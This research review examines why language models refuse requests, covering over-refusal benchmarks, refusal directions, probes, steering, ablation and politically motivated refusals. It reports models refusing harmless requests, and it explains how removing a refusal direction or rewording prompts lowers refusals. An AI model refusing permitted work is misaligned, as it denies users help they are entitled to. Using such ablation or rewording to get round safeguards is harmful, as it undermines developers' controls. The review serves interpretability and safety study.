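# Refusal in language models: is there a general internal trigger, and can narrow training produce one?

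## How language models refuse, and what a general trigger would be

A large language model is a program that continues text one small piece at a time. Companies turn these models into chat assistants with further training, part of which teaches the model to decline certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon. A refusal is a response in which the model declines to do what the user asked. The training usually works on openly harmful requests, but it has a well-known side effect called over-refusal, in which the model declines harmless requests.

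In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) started with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta that had not yet been trained as an assistant. They trained it on 1,024 ordinary instructions with answers and 256 harmful requests with refusals. When asked how to blow up a balloon, the model apologised and said it could not explain anything that might cause harm or damage. It gave nearly the same reply when asked about blowing up a house. The model gave real answers to only 39% of the questions in XSTest, a standard set of harmless questions that look harmful.

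The apology could have had several causes inside the model. The model may have wrongly classified the question as dangerous, which set off a general reaction to danger. It may instead have a detector for explosions, one of many such detectors that each cause refusal separately. Or it may have learned to apologize in response to the words "blow up" without representing danger at all. Any of these would produce the same apology, but they would differ in how training on one subject affects others. A general trigger is a single internal representation that many topics share and that causes refusal when it is active. If the model has one, training in one subject could raise refusals in subjects that the training never touched, whereas a reaction to particular words would spread only to questions that contain them.

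### How refusal gets into a model

Language models are first pretrained to predict the next piece of text in a very large and mixed collection. This teaches them a good deal about harmful subjects but rather little about refusing requests. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal steps of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku using features, which are components of the model's internal state that tend to respond to one recognisable thing. They found very few refusal features among those they had extracted using pretraining text alone.

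Refusal comes mostly from the fine-tuning that follows. In the supervised form of it, developers collect pairs of a prompt x and a desired reply y, and for a harmful prompt the desired reply is a refusal. The procedure then adjusts the model to make this sum small:

−Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here π is the probability that the model gives to the next piece of the desired reply, given the prompt and the part of the reply already written. So the model learns to imitate the reply, piece by piece. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the whole objective as a weighted mix:

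α · (loss on harmful queries with refusals) + (1 − α) · (loss on benign queries with answers)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and a high value makes the model more resistant to harmful requests but somewhat less helpful with ordinary ones. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which cites earlier experiments by Bianchi and colleagues, a training set with only about 5% refusal pairs is often enough for a model to reply safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

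This objective doesn't specify why a request should be refused. Any property that the harmful examples share and the ordinary ones lack will help lower the loss, whether that property is danger, a topic or a turn of phrase. More data of the same kind doesn't solve this problem. Xue and colleagues focus on refusal cues, which are harmless wording in harmful training examples that becomes tied to refusal. They call these "refusal triggers", but this report calls them cues because they are pieces of text, whereas the general trigger defined above is a state of the model.

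Many developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own replies and a scoring rule rewards the better ones. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI first instils the behaviour through supervised training, then refines it with reinforcement learning. For the older reasoning model o3, the reward depended on whether the model had correctly refused. For GPT-5, OpenAI replaced that yes-or-no reward with a product, r = h · s, where h scores how helpful the reply is and s scores how well it keeps to the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. An unsafe reply has s = 0, so it gets no reward however helpful it is. A curt "I can't help with that" has s = 1 but a low h, so its reward is small, while a general answer that leaves out the dangerous detail can get a large one.

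A model with this training may react to a sensitive topic by becoming vaguer, and a simple count of refusals would miss that reaction. Kim and Kim allowed for similar replies in their scoring, and their figure of 39% leaves out those that partly refuse or hedge too much.

### Refusals that come from outside the model

Some refusals that users see come from a classifier rather than from this training. A classifier is a second, smaller system, often included in chat products, that monitors the conversation and can stop it. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Handle streaming refusals*, a block by a classifier arrives with its own machine-readable code, while a refusal written by the model arrives as ordinary text.

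In a consumer app, it is easy to miss the difference between a model refusing a request and a classifier blocking it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology questions when it released its model Claude Fable 5. When the classifier fired, the product passed the request to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. An update in August 2026 cut these fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic had set the classifier to fire on many requests it knew were probably benign, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledges that users experience this as the model refusing.

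But the model may have had no part in it. When a harmless virology question goes unanswered in the app, that is evidence of where Anthropic set a threshold. The 85% improvement required no change in what Fable 5 itself would decline. Evidence about internal triggers has to come from replies the model wrote, preferably from models whose internals researchers can inspect.

### What there is to look at inside

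A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters. For each token, at each of a few dozen layers, the model holds an activation, which is a list of several thousand numbers representing the text at that point. The running activation at each token is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it. Attention layers carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the layers between them process the information at each token separately.

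*Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) gives a useful rough picture of how the residual stream changes with depth. Early layers represent little more than the words themselves, middle layers add richer properties of the text, and late layers turn these into the next output token. The stream therefore carries both the model's interpretation of the request and information about what it will write next, so a researcher who reads it at one layer and one token may find either or both.

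The choice of token matters as much as the choice of layer. Chat formats place a few fixed tokens after the user's text, such as a marker that ends the user's turn and another that opens the assistant's. These template tokens are the same for every request, so if the activation at one of them differs between the balloon question and a question about pancakes, the difference must have come from the request through attention. This makes template tokens a convenient place to read activations, though they come late, immediately before the reply begins.

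Thousands of numbers are hard to interpret directly. A sparse autoencoder is a second, separate network that learns to rewrite an activation x as a sum of a few features:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern of activation, and each z measures how strongly that pattern is present. Nearly all the z's are zero for any one text. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts on which its z is high, and might call it "infectious disease" or "harmful request". The names are human guesses, and the sum is only approximate. Lindsey and colleagues used a related tool with 30 million features and estimate that it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

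### Directions and what one can do with them

Much of the work on refusal uses something simpler than an autoencoder. Treat each activation as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is a line in that space along which some property varies. To find a refusal direction, one averages the activations on prompts that the model refuses, averages those on prompts that it answers, and subtracts:

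d = mean(refused) − mean(answered)

Dividing d by its length gives r, which points the same way and has length 1. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) estimates such directions from only 32 prompts of each kind.

The rest of the mathematics needs one operation, the dot product u · v: multiply the matching numbers of two lists and add up the results. With |u| for the length of u,

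- cosine similarity, (u · v) / (|u| |v|), is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles;
- projection, x · r, measures how far the activation x lies along r;
- steering, x + αr, adds the direction with strength α;
- ablation, x − (x · r)r, removes from x whatever lies along r and leaves the rest alone.

(The α here is a strength of steering and has no connection with the α of the training objective.)

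Steering tests whether a direction is enough to cause refusal, and ablation tests whether refusal depends on that direction. Strong enough steering in any direction will disturb a model, so Joad and colleagues also steer with random directions for comparison.

A direction found by subtraction contains everything that differs between the two sets of prompts. The refused prompts are mostly harmful and the answered ones mostly harmless, but they probably differ in tone and vocabulary too. Arditi and colleagues use "refusal direction" as a convenient label and allow that the direction might represent harm or danger, or might not match any concept a person could name.

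Two directions can be very similar only because they share one component. Suppose that activations had only three numbers, and that, relative to ordinary prompts, prompts on topic A shift the activation by (2, 1, 0) and prompts on topic B shift it by (2, 0, 1). The dot product of the shifts is 2·2 + 1·0 + 0·1 = 4 and each has length √5, so their cosine is 4/5 = 0.8, and they look like minor variants of each other. Removing the first axis, (1, 0, 0), leaves (0, 1, 0) for topic A and (0, 0, 1) for topic B, and the cosine between these is zero.

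The cosine doesn't determine which part of the shift causes refusal. Suppose a researcher who has only seen topic A finds its direction, (2, 1, 0)/√5, and removes it from the activations on topic B. What remains of B's shift is (0.4, −0.8, 1). If the model refuses whenever the first number exceeds 1, it now stops refusing topic B, even though no prompts on topic B were used to find the direction. If it refuses topic B because of the third number, it still refuses, because that number is still 1. The same geometry is compatible with both a general trigger and a topic-specific detector, and only an intervention can distinguish them. In a real model, researchers also don't know the shared axis beforehand.

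### Four hypotheses

The evidence on refusal bears on four accounts of how a model gets from a request to a refusal. The accounts are idealised, and more than one could well be true of the same model.

On the first account, there is a general trigger upstream of refusal. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found features for particular harms, such as backdoors in hacking, that are active mostly on ordinary text. These feed other features that respond to many kinds of harmful request in a conversation, which in turn lead to refusal. They suggest that pretraining supplies the separate categories of harm and fine-tuning then connects them. However, the same analysis found that the refusal features fall loosely into several groups rather than one. Arditi and colleagues propose a stronger hypothesis, that many different harmful prompts converge on one intermediate feature. In a range of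 open models, they found a single direction that blocks refusal when removed and induces it when added.

Alternatively, the model may have separate topic detectors, each of which causes refusal by its own route. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* reports a possible example in Google's small model Gemma-2-2b-it, using borderline prompts that the model normally answers, including one about a laboratory experiment. Amplifying an "infectious disease" feature made the model refuse, and the content of the refusal matched the feature. This is consistent with separate detectors but doesn't establish them, because the disease feature could act by setting off a general trigger further along. Removing the disease feature's contribution would provide evidence for separate detectors if refusals about disease stopped while refusals about fraud continued.

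A model can react to a prompt's surface wording without representing harm or topic. Kim and Kim describe a prompt as carrying two signals, its meaning and its surface pattern of words, and their balloon example looks like a reaction to the surface. The natural test is a matched pair of prompts, similar in topic and form, only one of which should be refused. A model that reacts to wording will refuse both or answer both.

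Sensitivity to wording is weaker evidence for this hypothesis than it seems, though. Yuan and colleagues gave o3 two prompts asking for the same technical data on setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model answered the one worded like an engineering exercise and refused the one that opened by asking how to light the charge. In its written reasoning before the refusal, o3 classed the request as one about explosives and cited the policy against weapons. The wording seems to have changed how the model classified the request, and a general trigger could then have produced the refusal.

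The remaining possibility is that separate detectors share only an output step. Each topic, or each reason for declining, would have its own representation while the model processes the request. The paths would join only when the model selects a reply, in a step that amounts to "begin with an apology". Joad and colleagues' image of a shared control knob fits this best. They found different directions for different kinds of refusal, and turning up any one of them made the model refuse more of everything.

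The table sets out what each hypothesis predicts for three kinds of test.

| Hypothesis | Removing one representation early, while the model processes the request | Intervening on one direction just before the reply | Training the model to refuse on topic A only |
|---|---|---|---|
| General trigger upstream | Can stop refusals on many topics at once | Changes refusals on all topics | Refusal can spread to other sensitive topics, and less to plainly harmless ones |
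| Separate topic detectors | Stops refusals on one topic only | Changes refusals on one topic only | Refusal stays close to topic A |
| Surface wording | Stops refusals wherever one phrase occurs | Depends on whether the phrases share an output step | Refusal follows the wording of the training prompts into any topic |
| Shared output step only | Stops refusals on one topic only | Changes refusals on all topics | Refusal stays close to topic A, or rises everywhere if training makes the output step easier to set off |

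The entries for training are the least certain, because they rest on the assumption that fine-tuning strengthens what is already in the model rather than building a new route to refusal. That assumption may be false in a given case.

In the middle column, the general trigger and the shared output step make the same prediction. In the three-number example, a researcher might measure the shifts at the last template token, just before the reply. Removing the first axis would stop refusals on both topics, and adding it would make the model refuse a request for a pancake recipe. Both results fit either explanation, because the first number might represent "this request is sensitive" or only "the reply will start with an apology". An experiment confined to that token and the layers after it can't easily distinguish the two. Joad and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own autoencoder analysis,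 which reads the model at the token before the reply and so captures the commitment to respond but may miss earlier features that the input drives.

Separating the two hypotheses requires looking at activations on the tokens of the user's text, or at earlier layers. If a general trigger exists, the activations on topics A and B should already share a component there, and removing it should stop refusals on both. If the topics share a component only at the output, the early shifts would look more like (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and removing one would not stop refusals on the other topic.

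The position does seem to make a difference. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises work by Zhao and colleagues that found a direction for harmfulness at the user's instruction and a separate direction for refusal at the template tokens after it. Using sparse autoencoders, *Understanding Refusal in Language Models* (2025) also found separate sets of features for harm and refusal, with the harm features acting on the refusal features. Some representation of harm therefore seems to come before the refusal and influence it, at least in the models studied. These findings do not show whether it is one representation that serves many topics or a collection of separate ones under a common label.

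## What sets off refusals in released models

Most of what researchers know about over-refusal comes from sending prompts to finished models and counting how often they decline. The first prompt set made for this purpose was XSTest. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 250 hand-written harmless questions in ten categories, whose wording resembles dangerous requests. XSTest also contains unsafe questions of similar form, so a model can't do well by answering everything. OR-Bench extends the idea to 80,000 prompts, and many studies use only its hard subset of 1,319.

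In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) asked Llama 2 "How do I kill a Python process?", a safe XSTest question about stopping a running program. The model declined to advise on harming any living being, "including a Python process".

### Current rates

Al Hasan and Biswas audited 21 open models, most of them small and several generations old. Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8%, and Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.7%.

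Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 prompts from ten public collections to six more recent commercial models in August 2026. Two judge models from other companies read each reply, which counted as a refusal only if both judges classed it as one. The table gives the percentage of prompts to which each model wrote a refusal. FalseReject is a newer set of harmless prompts that tend to provoke refusals, and the StrongREJECT prompts are harmful.

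| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench, hard subset | FalseReject | StrongREJECT (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 | 80.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 | 97.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 | 82.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 | 97.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 | 97.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 | 94.9 |

XSTest is now so easy that it no longer distinguishes these models, but the harder sets still do. Those sets rely on their builders' judgments about which prompts are harmless, and some of those judgments may be disputable.

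If models shared one trigger and differed only in its threshold, those that refuse more harmful requests should also refuse more harmless ones. Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini fit this pattern, but Gemini 3 Flash doesn't, since it refused 95% of the harmful prompts and only 7% of the hard OR-Bench ones. Across their open models, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (r = −0.03) between refusing harmless prompts and complying with harmful ones. These results are only weak evidence against a general trigger, because models can also differ in how accurately they represent danger. The measure of harmful compliance was also noisy. Two judge models agreed on it only loosely (r = 0.36), compared with r = 0.99 for refusals of harmless prompts.

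Most of the refusals in Jordan's data don't seem random. Jordan took the harmless prompts that a model had refused and gave it each one four more times. Depending on the model, 2% to 15% of these prompts then got a mix of refusals and answers, though looser counting rules raise that share to as much as a third.

GPT-5 mini often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered anyway. Searching for such phrases gave a refusal rate of 32.8% over all the prompts, but the judges, who read whole replies, found a rate of 20.9%. In this model at least, an output step that only selects an apologetic opening would not be enough to produce a refusal.

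The table leaves out blocks by classifiers, which matter a lot for Anthropic's models. On the hard OR-Bench prompts, a classifier stopped a further 17.4% of the requests to Opus 5, so it caused nearly three quarters of what a user would count as over-refusal. Such blocks also affect newer Claude models. In *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of how well models simulate environments in text, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 each refused about 41% of the items, and Anthropic's classifiers for cyber content accounted for over 99% of refusals by the four Claude models that refused. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that Fable 5 refused nearly all of a test on rare diseases, and that the blocks came before it had written anything. Three other models, two of them also from Anthropic, refused none of it.

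Sometimes even the people running a test can't tell where a refusal originates. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) had Opus 5.5 choose between a sure option and a gamble. In the version about autonomy, the model refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option did. The choice is the same in either order, so the paper attributes the refusals to wording. But a safety filter returned these refusals with a code and no reason, so the filter, rather than the model, may be sensitive to order.

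### Wording and meaning

Matched prompts share most of their text, so comparing them helps identify what in a prompt caused a refusal, which a refusal rate alone doesn't do. Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 sets of three protein-design requests. The requests in each set have the same task but different target proteins: a harmless human protein, one from a dangerous pathogen, and one from a more tightly controlled agent or a toxin.

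Across 19 models, refusal rates rose with the risk of the target. The gap was largest for Grok 4.20, whose refusal rate was 79 percentage points higher on the riskiest prompts than on the harmless ones. Kimi K2.6 refused about 95% of all prompts, so it must have refused more than four in five of the harmless ones, which looks more like a reaction to the whole topic than to the risk. We can learn little here from Anthropic's models, because 99.8% of their refusals carried the same safety code, which suggests filtering.

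Grok's result shows that the task alone did not set off its refusals, but not that the model represented the danger of each protein. One of the risky prompts calls its target a "toxin" and a "select agent", the US legal term for the most tightly controlled pathogens and toxins, so a model that had only learned to refuse prompts containing those words would also score well.

Al Hasan and Biswas report refusals that seem linked to words for groups of people. When a user wrote of being proud to be Jewish, Llama-3-8B replied that it could not provide anything that might seem discriminatory. They also report results on ToxiGen, a collection of hateful and harmless statements about groups. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of the harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, compared with 8.6% of the harmless prompts overall. They conclude that such keywords alone can trigger refusal, but the prompts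 about different groups are not matched, so they may differ in more than the group they name.

### Adding one word to a prompt

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, ran a more controlled test by keeping the request fixed and adding one unrelated word. They used eight open models of up to 27 billion parameters: five sizes of Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-4-E2B and Phi-4-mini. Each model answered each prompt ten times. A judge model counted a reply as a refusal if the assistant said it could not or would not do what the user asked, even if some help followed.

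The added words came from a list of 99 terms for harms. The comparison across models used 130 requests from a dataset of harmful prompts, each of which every model had answered at least twice in ten earlier attempts. Adding a harm word to the end of the prompt raised the refusal rate in every model, by between 10 percentage points in the smallest Qwen model and 49 in the largest. These extra refusals are not over-refusals, because the requests were already harmful. The experiment shows that one word can lead a model to refuse a request that it sometimes answers and sometimes refuses.

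The word had this effect even when the model could tell that it didn't belong. In a separate chat, the researchers asked Qwen3.5-4B to name the word that someone had inserted by accident. On prompts where it named the right word with a probability above 0.90, adding the word at the end still raised refusal by 0.33.

They also changed words that were a normal part of a request. In harmless OR-Bench prompts that a model refused, replacing one well-chosen word with a synonym lowered refusal by 3 to 28 points, while replacing an unimportant word changed it by at most 2 points. However, two independent judge models found that only 61% and 79% of the rewritten prompts still asked for the same thing. On the prompts that both accepted, refusal fell by 2 to 16 points. Refusal therefore still depended somewhat on wording, but much of the original effect may have come from changes in meaning.

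### A direction shared by harm words

To find out what the added words do inside the models, Zhang and colleagues read the residual stream at the last two template tokens, in a late layer. They appended 24 harm words to each of 96 prompts, and gave every harm word a neutral partner of similar length, such as "garden" for "bomb". For prompt p and word pair w, with h for the activation, the shift due to harm is

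D(p, w) = h(p, harm word) − h(p, neutral word)

Both sides of the comparison use the same prompt, so the effects of the prompt itself and of having a stray word at the end cancel out. The form of the request also stays constant, which helps answer the objection that refusal directions track form rather than danger.

The design is called crossed because every prompt meets every pair. That makes it possible to split each shift into four parts:

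D(p, w) = μ + A(p) + B(w) + I(p, w)

Here μ is the average of all 2,304 shifts. A(p) is the average shift for prompt p minus μ, B(w) is the average shift for word pair w minus μ, and I(p, w) is what remains of the shift for that combination. Because every prompt is paired with every word pair, the average squared lengths of the four parts add up to the average squared length of the whole shift, so each part accounts for a share of that total.

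In Qwen3.5-4B, at the earlier of the two tokens, the part shared by the harm words, μ, accounted for 0.30 of the squared length, twice the 0.15 from differences between the words. The prompts accounted for 0.32 and the combinations of word and prompt for 0.23, so a harm word's effect also depends a good deal on the request it is added to. At the later token, the shared part was somewhat smaller, at 0.21.

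An average can always be computed, so the researchers tested whether μ generalises by estimating it from some of the prompts and words and applying it to others. In 95% of the new combinations, the harm word moved the activation in the expected direction. Larger movements tended to accompany larger increases in refusal (a rank correlation of 0.65, after allowing for the average effect of each prompt and each word).

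Steering gave causal evidence in all eight models, using a separate direction for each. Adding 1.5 times the average shift to prompts without a harm word raised refusal by 0.04 to 0.39. Subtracting the same amount after a harm word undid 41% to 92% of the increase the word had caused. Random directions of the same length changed refusal by no more than 0.02.

The researchers scored 71,583 words in Qwen3.5-4B by appending each to a set of ordinary harmless prompts and measuring how far it moved the activation along the direction μ. They then appended each of the ten highest-scoring distinct words to 20 new harmless prompts that the model refused less than 1% of the time. Refusal rose by 0.37 compared with neutral words. The ten words include a slur, and most are sexual terms or terms for sexual abuse. None comes from the original list of 99.

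In 98.6% of the refusals, the reply treated the added word as part of the request, which suggests the model was not reacting to wording alone. A harmless request followed by a term for sexual abuse is arguably no longer harmless, and the model seems to have read it that way. If so, the word changed how the model understood the request, and a general representation of sensitive content could then have produced the refusal.

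The direction also responds to context, unlike a list of forbidden words. Safe and unsafe questions in XSTest often share the word "kill", but the direction ranks a random unsafe question above a random safe one between 94% and 99.8% of the time. The score of a single word also depends on the prompt it appears in. "Bomb" scored higher than 97% of words when the researchers appended it to harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B already refused, but higher than only 70% when they appended it to ordinary prompts.

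Zhang and colleagues also traced where the shift arises in Qwen3.5-4B. At the harm word's token, 70 to 88% of the difference from its neutral partner was specific to that word, and the difference barely predicted refusal. At the template tokens, the shared part was larger than the word-specific part from layer 12 of 32 onwards. Nearly all of the shift along μ came from layer 18 onwards, and 73% of it came from the components that process each token separately. Attention that read the harm word directly contributed about 1%, and the model attended no more to the harm word than to its partner. The model thus processes the harm word in early layers, and later layers add the shift towards refusal.

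This evidence fits more than one of the four accounts. Different words converge on one direction that can cause refusal, which counts against entirely separate routes. But they converge at the last tokens before the reply, where a general trigger and a shared output step would look the same. Something general about harm was already available at the word's own token, although the small shared part there might seem to favour the output step. A classifier using the information that attention passes on from that token could tell unfamiliar harm words from neutral ones with 92 to 98% accuracy. This does not show whether the model uses that information to decide on a refusal.

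It is also unclear how far the result extends to larger models. Qwen3.5-4B refuses 89% of the hard OR-Bench prompts, while the commercial models in Jordan's study wrote refusals to between 6% and 33% of them. A model that refuses fewer harmless prompts may depend less on single words.

### Political refusals

The harms in these experiments are mostly violent, sexual or criminal, but models also refuse political requests that involve no such harm. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested four models from Chinese developers, four from American developers and two small open models. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, differing only in the names of the cities and the government.

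The Chinese-developed models refused 86% of the requests about China, 24% of those about a foreign country and 29% of those about an invented place. Kimi K2.6, for example, gave a practical plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city, but withheld one for the same petition in Chinese cities and pointed the user to official channels instead. The American models refused 23% of the requests about China and almost none of the others.

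The Chinese-developed models also refused requests to organise other people more often (60%) than requests that only expressed an opinion (33%). The gap remained among requests that favoured the government, with refusal rates of 54% for organising and 24% for opinions. For non-political activities, organising raised the refusal rate by only 8 percentage points, so a reaction to the language of organising can't explain most of the effect.

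Three of the four Chinese-developed models seem able to distinguish opinion from organising. When Liu and colleagues asked them to classify requests instead of helping with them, they correctly labelled political criticism as involving no mobilisation 95% of the time. Yet the four models together refused 42% of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone. The fourth model, Doubao, usually refused even to classify requests about organising in China, but never refused to classify the matching non-political ones. Classifying a request doesn't help anyone organise a protest, so Doubao's refusals seem to depend on the subject of the request rather than the task.

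These comparisons within a model are stronger evidence than the comparison between countries. Liu and colleagues also tested whether the gap between Chinese and American models is larger for political requests than for other harmful ones. They found an 18-point difference, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.24) and disappeared when they left out two of the American models. They counted blocks by a platform's content review as refusals, so some of the refusals may come from outside the models.

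Counting refusals can understate how often a model withholds political help. When the researchers repeated the test in Chinese, 23% of answers to political requests avoided the task without openly declining, compared with 2% in English. *Refusal Steering* (2025), which used steering to alter political refusals, also found that Chinese models changed the subject or left information out.

Liu and colleagues offer three possible reasons why the models refuse requests for even mild criticism: developers may be cautious because the rules are uncertain, training on other harms may have spilled over into politics, or the pretraining data may already contain the bias. They can't distinguish between these from behaviour alone. One would expect spillover if politics and physical danger shared a trigger, but deliberate training on political examples could produce the same refusals through a separate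 detector.

A list of refused topics, however long, is not enough to establish whether a model has a general trigger for refusal. If a model declines to help with a petition and with a bomb, one representation of sensitive content may have caused both refusals, or separate detectors for politics and weapons may have caused one each. Any topic added to the list could likewise use the common trigger or have its own detector.

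## What probes find in a model's activations

A general trigger and a set of separate detectors should look different in the activations while the model processes a request. Researchers usually look for this difference with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict one property, such as harmfulness, from the activations.

To train a probe, a researcher runs some hundreds of labelled prompts through the model and records the activation x at one token and one layer. The probe turns x into a probability:

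p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

Here w is a list of weights as long as the activation, and b is a single number that sets the threshold. With y = 1 for harmful prompts and y = 0 for harmless ones, training adjusts w and b to make this quantity small:

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ|w|²

The last term penalises large weights, because a probe with thousands of weights can otherwise fit a few hundred prompts by relying on chance patterns in the sample. Training the probe doesn't change the language model. The weights w form a direction in activation space, like a refusal direction found by subtraction, but they are trained to separate the two groups as cleanly as possible.

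Researchers often report a probe's success as an AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A high AUROC means that the activations contain information about harmfulness in a form that a simple classifier can read, but researchers need an intervention to test whether the model's refusals depend on that information.

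### Why the test needs new topics

In the earlier example with three numbers, sensitive prompts shifted the activation by (2, 1, 0) on topic A and by (2, 0, 1) on topic B. A probe with weights (0, 1, 0) separates sensitive from ordinary prompts perfectly on topic A but cannot separate them on topic B. A probe with weights (1, 0, 0) works on both. If every test prompt comes from topic A, both probes score perfectly, even though only the second measures a shift that the two topics share.

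Adding topic B to the training data doesn't solve this. A probe with weights (0, 1, 1) also scores perfectly on both topics, by adding two topic detectors and ignoring the axis that the topics share. With more topics in the training set, a probe can combine more detectors. Only testing the probe on a topic absent from the training data can show whether it has found a shared representation.

A prompt's topic is also very easy to read from the activations. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to sort harmful prompts into ten overlapping categories, such as harassment, controlled substances and illegal weapons. They used Qwen2.5-7B's activations at the last token of the prompt, with 10,583 prompts for training and 982 for testing. At the best layer, block 22 of 28, the average AUROC was 0.937. With shuffled labels it was 0.497, close to chance,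 so the high score wasn't an artifact of the procedure.

But the score was already 0.903 at block 0, the first in the model, and the later layers added only about 0.03. The readout was taken at the last token of the prompt, which is a template token, so whatever it found there had arrived through a single round of attention. One round can do little more than collect the words of the prompt. A classifier that recognises the names of drugs and guns would probably account for most of this score.

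Other probes for harm also have scores that vary little across layers. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) reports AUROCs of at least 0.94 for its subcategories of harm at every layer but one. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports AUROCs above 0.92 for harmful intent from the early layers onward in three of four model families. The scores would probably rise with depth if a model needed many layers to identify a request as dangerous.

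A more direct check is to train a second classifier on the words alone. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) did this with XSTest, whose safe and unsafe questions share much of their vocabulary. The best words-only classifier reached an AUROC of 0.728, while the probes reached 0.878 to 0.931 across four model families, so the probes evidently detected something beyond the words.

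That advantage shrank when the same classifiers were tested on OR-Bench, which other researchers had written using a different method. The probes' scores fell to between 0.669 and 0.840, against 0.640 for the words-only classifier, so their lead ranged from 0.03 to 0.20 across model families. At its default threshold, a probe would have blocked roughly a third of the harmless requests that sound dangerous. The probes do detect more than vocabulary, but how much of this carries over to new prompts depends on the model family.

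### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

A probe can also mislead because models refuse most harmful prompts and answer most harmless ones, so a probe trained on ordinary examples can't distinguish the harmfulness of a request from the model's upcoming refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two by looking at the models' mistakes, where they answered harmful requests or refused harmless ones.

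The researchers tested the chat models Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. All three refused fewer harmful requests without the template tokens that follow the instruction. Llama 3's refusal rate fell from 96% to 59%. The last token of the instruction already has access to the whole request, so the researchers suspected that the model represents harmfulness there and forms the refusal only at the template tokens.

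To test this, they averaged the activations of harmful prompts that the model refused, and separately those of harmless prompts that it answered. They then scored each mistaken case by which average it resembled more:

s(h) = cos(h, mean of refused harmful) − cos(h, mean of answered harmless)

A positive score means the activation h is closer to those of the refused harmful prompts. At the last token of the instruction, harmful requests that the model had answered mostly got positive scores and harmless requests that it had refused mostly got negative ones, so the activations there were grouped by harm. At the last template token the pattern reversed, and harmless requests that the model refused were grouped with the refused harmful ones. The researchers repeated the comparison at the tokens between these two and just before them. The activations for both kinds of mistake were grouped by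 harm in all three models only at the last token of the instruction.

Llama 3, for example, refused to explain how to "strangle" options, a trading strategy. If this case matches the average, the model's activations at the end of the instruction represented the question as harmless, even though the model refused to answer it.

The prompts came from several collections, which complicates this reading. The refused harmless questions came from XSTest, as did some of the answered harmless ones, so the two groups may resemble each other in style as much as in harmlessness. Style alone can't explain why the sorting reverses at the template token, since the prompts there are the same, but it could still account for part of the apparent sorting by harm at the earlier token.

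### Asking the model whether a request is harmful

Zhao and colleagues therefore used steering. They took the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts at the last instruction token as a harmfulness direction, and the difference between average activations on refused and answered prompts at the last template token as a refusal direction. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction at the best layer made the model refuse 94% of harmless prompts, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse all of them. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

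A refusal after steering could mean that the model now represents the request as harmful, or only that steering has pushed it towards an apology. In the reply-inversion test, these two possibilities lead to different answers. The prompt says what a user wants to do and asks the model to answer "Certainly" if this could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't. A model often begins a helpful reply with "Certainly", but here the word means that the request is harmful.

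Qwen2 normally answered "No" on harmless requests. Adding the harmfulness direction made it start to answer "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". On harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not change it. Llama 3 behaved similarly, though the researchers had to reword the question for different models because small ones sometimes ignored it.

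The result for the harmfulness direction is strong evidence, because a mere push towards refusing would have produced more "No" answers, not fewer. The evidence that the refusal direction doesn't change the judgment is weaker. That direction may simply favour the word "No", which would keep the answer at "No" even if the judgment had changed. Subtracting it from harmless requests tended to produce "Certainly", which is consistent with this explanation. Answering "No" to a question is also different from declining to answer it.

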